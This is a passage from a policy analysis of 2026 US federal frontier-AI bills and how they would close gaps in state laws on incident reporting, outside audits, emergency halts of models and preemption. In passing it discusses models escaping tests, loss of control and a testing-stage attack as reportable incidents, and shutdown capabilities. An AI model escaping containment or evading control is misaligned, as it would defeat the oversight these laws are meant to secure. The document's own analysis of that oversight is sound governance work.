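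A mistake shared by several states' laws is harder to fix than it was to copy, because correcting one law doesn't change the others. If California's legislature widened its definition of an incident in 2027, large developers would have to send California the new reports about incidents anywhere in the country. New York's office might be able to make the same change by regulation. Illinois's legislature would probably have to pass another bill before the state's emergency agency received the same reports.

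## Do the federal bills close the gaps in the state laws?

The federal bills of 2026 would close most of the gaps in the state laws, but Congress has not passed any of them. The FRONTIER Act, the most detailed of them, would make companies report escaped models even when nobody got hurt, require licensed assessors at the biggest developers, and let the Secretary of Commerce halt a dangerous model. But the July version would have stopped states from setting stricter rules on some of the same subjects, and would have let officials raise the compute threshold but never lower it.

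### Six months of proposals

| Date (2026) | Proposal | What exists | Main idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| **June 4** | Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | A federal version of the state laws, with a three-year freeze on state rules for AI development |
| **July 23** | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill | Minimum standards, licensed assessors and emergency orders |
| **July 23** | AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Shutdown orders from the Department of Homeland Security |
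| **September** | Senate negotiations | Press reports only | A duty of care and a power to block releases |
| **November** | Revised FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Evaluations and a power to block models, without displacing stronger state laws |
| **November 19, then December** | SAFE AI Act | Outline, then discussion draft | A new regulator, evaluations and a power to block models |
| **December** | MONITOR Act | Bill | Government approval before a model's release |

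Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the work on the first two House texts. Their June draft was 269 pages long and applied its framework duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they dropped the parts on the workforce, cybersecurity and research, and introduced a revised version of the rest as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, guesses that the dropped parts were included to attract votes.

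The Senate talks are harder to assess because nobody has published a bill text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. According to the report, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks and had not settled how much power the government would get.

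Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). By December 4 they had a discussion draft, and Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act as the strongest and most comprehensive bills so far, and describes the revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive of the three.

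### A minimum standard

Under the state laws, a company decides what to promise in its safety framework. Section 3(b) of the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. The Under Secretary would then have to review them every year.

The bill is less clear about what would happen to a company whose framework fell short of the minimum requirements. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says frameworks must conform to those requirements, but section 4, which orders companies to write frameworks and sets the penalties, doesn't mention them. A court would probably read section 4 together with the section on minimum requirements, since the regulations would otherwise be pointless, but a sentence in section 4 requiring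 frameworks to conform would remove the doubt.

Section 4 also seems to omit an item by mistake. Its list of topics closely follows California's but leaves out the item on safeguards a developer applies to a dangerous model, even though two later items refer to "such mitigation". The Under Secretary could fix this by regulation.

The bill also requires the outside assessors of the biggest companies to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer can meet this standard without adopting safeguards that are well worth their cost. Suppose a model will probably bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model passes. If a $1 billion safeguard would halve the chance of disaster,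 it would prevent $50 billion in expected damage. A duty of reasonable care would require that safeguard, but the bill's test would not, because the model passes without it.

The Senate negotiators' duty of care might do better. Stan reports that it would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The wording does not exist yet, and it will determine whether companies must take every sensible precaution or merely have the right goal.

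### Outside checks

The July FRONTIER Act has two layers of verification. Section 4(c) copies Illinois's yearly compliance audit almost word for word and extends it nationwide. It would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years.

Section 5 would require an outside judgment of whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, which Illinois's law does not. It covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. They would have to hire an independent verification organization, licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess their safety work, including the risks from models they use only internally, at least every six months. The assessor would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could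 not soften it first. Officials could also demand the unredacted report, which Illinois's audit clause does not let them do.

After a critical report, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations. The assessor then has a week to say whether that response is adequate. But section 5 does not clearly require the company to carry out the recommendations. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might add that requirement. If they don't, a company could respond on time, have its response judged inadequate, and still change nothing, unless the danger was serious enough for an emergency order.

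The duty also has no firm starting date. It begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an assessor that can take on a client, and the bill sets no deadline for licensing one. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the government should do the checking itself at first, because an independent private market for it does not yet exist. This is a sensible answer to the timing problem, provided the government can hire the experts.

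Licensed assessors could not be sued over a catastrophe unless their willful misconduct killed or seriously injured someone. Without some protection, few firms would take a job where one mistake could bankrupt them. The main reason left for assessors to be careful is the threat of losing their license. The Under Secretary must revoke it if models the assessor verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

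The White House may get the companies audited sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. A president can easily drop such a demand, so a statute would still be useful.

### Incidents that hurt nobody

Section 2(7) of the July FRONTIER Act removes the words that made California's reporting duty narrow. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights and loss of control would both count as critical safety incidents, whether or not anyone was injured. The Hugging Face attack would almost certainly have qualified. The company would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it had occurred, as in New York's original bill.

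The bill does not define loss of control, so the Commerce Department might receive many trivial reports, or companies might adopt their own narrow definitions. Finding a dangerous ability in a test would not count as an incident. The reporting clause also does not require companies to monitor their models well enough to notice an incident.

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to go beyond reporting. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, he sought a committee vote in September and new language on containing models. The July text does omit containment. Its framework list covers stopping people from taking the weights out, but not stopping a model from getting out of a test. How much the addition would help depends on whether it required companies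 to meet a standard or only to describe what they do.

The penalties are tougher than California's. The cap is the same, $1 million per violation, but each day counts as a separate violation, courts can issue injunctions, and smaller frontier developers can be fined too. If a company gained $20 million by skipping promised tests and had a 50% chance of being fined the maximum, its expected penalty would equal its gain after 40 days.

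### Who could halt a model?

Section 8 of the July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". It works in two stages:

1. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if there is no time. The company can then ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order.
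2. A final order needs a written finding with reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, which is only about 7% of daily revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. Executives would probably worry more about prison, because a person who willfully broke an order could also get ten years.

The word "imminent" may restrict the power less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Under a literal reading, a model that might cause a disaster in two years already poses a present risk. Companies would argue that "imminent" must mean more than that. Courts would have to decide how soon the danger has to be, unless Congress specified it in the bill.

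The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. Developers would also have to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). This requirement, which is similar to one in California's vetoed SB 1047, matters because an order is of little use if the developer cannot carry it out.

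Congress would need to reconcile the two July bills before passing both. The FRONTIER Act would make its section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorize such a restriction only if it expressly referred to that section. Without that reference, Homeland Security might be unable to use its new power under the other bill in the cases it was meant for.

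The MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. When officials are slow, a licensing system keeps a harmless model off the market, whereas the emergency power in section 8 leaves a dangerous one in use. Approval at release also comes too late to prevent accidents during testing, which is when the Hugging Face attack happened.

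An order under section 8 covers modified versions of a model, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. It would not bind someone unconnected to them who runs a downloaded open-weight model.

### Updating the rules

Rules that an agency can revise should keep up with AI better than a statute, and the annual review of framework standards is a clear improvement on the state laws. But Section 3(f) lets the Under Secretary only "increase" the computing, revenue and spending thresholds that determine coverage, not reduce them.

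This is backwards for the compute threshold, which was already too high to cover some of the best Claude models of 2026. The bill even requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which will usually be a reason to lower the threshold. The sponsors may have wanted to protect small firms as computing gets cheaper, but they could have done that through the revenue and spending tests alone.

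Those tests leave a gap of their own because the heavier duties apply only to developers that exceed both the spending threshold and the $50 million revenue threshold. A lab that had spent $3 billion but sold nothing would be exempt from those duties.

The bill would let the Under Secretary ask for more information in incident reports, but it does not expressly let the Under Secretary add new kinds of incident. ARI argued in 2025 that a federal agency needs authority over both coverage and reportable incidents.

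### Federal floors and federal ceilings

Congress can write a federal rule as a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so California can set its own more than twice as high. A floor displaces only weaker state rules, so it cannot directly reduce anyone's legal protection. A ceiling displaces stricter rules too. If Congress gave companies 15 days to report an incident and barred states from requiring faster reports, New York would lose its 72-hour deadline.

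A strong federal law that bars states from setting stricter rules can still protect people better than a collection of weak state laws, especially in the 47 states without a law of their own. But it may weaken over time if the federal agency stops enforcing it or the technology outgrows it, and states could not make up for that.

| Version | State rules it would displace | For how long |
|---|---|---|
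| **June draft** | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, even if stricter | Three years |
| **July bill** | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, even if stricter | No end date |
| **November revision** | At most, rules weaker than the federal ones | Not applicable to stricter rules |

The June draft was the broadest, and its preemption would have lasted three years. DLA Piper's *US Federal* notes that it exempted laws of general applicability but could have displaced all three frontier safety laws. It would also have displaced a California law that requires developers to post summaries of their training data. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) points out that this law has no size threshold, so startups and open-source developers must comply too.

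The July bill narrowed the clause to three subjects but removed the end date. The clause would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas. According to the sponsors' summary, it is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but a state could argue that obligations already in force are not new.

The clause would also have created a gap, because it covers incidents involving any AI model, while the federal reporting duty covers only frontier models. States could not have required reports on dangerous models below 10^26 operations, and the federal government would not have collected them either. The bill could have displaced the milder state laws but left in place a stricter duty of reasonable care like SB 1047's, because that duty is not a rule about transparency, auditing or reporting.

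### The case for a single rule

In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump argued that fifty sets of state rules make compliance harder, especially for startups, and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules. One sponsor, Representative Scott Franklin, said the bill would let small innovators build technology "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

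OpenAI proposed its own federal blueprint in June. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), it would write the three states' approach into federal law, strengthen the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and then preempt state law.

The patchwork argument is fairly good for AI laws in general but weak for these three state laws, which are nearly identical, exempt startups from most duties and cost large developers little. A better argument is that catastrophic risk is a national problem. Federal officials have classified intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers, and an order to halt a model makes more sense coming from them than from California officials. This supports having a federal law, but it doesn't justify forbidding states from asking for faster reports.

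### Too weak, or too powerful?

Safety groups objected most to preemption. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the June draft a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. The Institute for Law & AI judged the draft the best federal attempt so far but said it should not pass without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

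The July bill partly met both demands. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, praised its narrower preemption and strong auditing, in statements collected by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. This omission is serious because employees may see what a company hides from its assessor. California's and Illinois's whistleblower protections would probably have survived, but the bill would have given workers in Texas no new protection.

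On September 16, a coalition of safety and consumer groups asked the Senate for binding safety standards set by the government instead of the companies, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that left states free to go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). By December, the three leading bills met the last demand. Hashim and colleagues call that "a remarkable shift in what’s politically acceptable", which is a fair description because the main House draft six months earlier would have frozen state laws.

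The opposite fear, that a president would use these powers for politics, is plausible. In early 2026 the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on how the military could use its models. An official with the power to suspend models could use it to punish a company in a similar dispute and claim the reason was safety.

Section 8 has some protections against this. The Secretary must give reasons, notify Congress within three days and publish final orders. Making the section the only route would also limit the informal pressure that the White House can apply now, although an official could get around that by citing a ground other than catastrophic risk. The provisional order is the weak point, because for up to 45 days courts could review it only on a constitutional claim, and the Secretary could issue it even if the Under Secretary's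 experts disagreed. Letting a judge review the order within a week would fix most of this while still letting the government act quickly. The Senate negotiators were considering a right to challenge a blocked release in federal court.

### What happens in January 2027

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will expire. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on H.R. 9925 after the House referred it to two committees on July 23. Sponsors who want to continue will have to reintroduce their bills, and they could easily fix the drafting when they do.

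Democrats won the November elections, so the new Congress should be less willing to preempt strong state laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible. Trump can still veto a bill that lacks the single national rule he has asked for, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. A compromise might trade some preemption for stronger federal powers, as the July bill did. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on January 1, two days before the new Congress begins.
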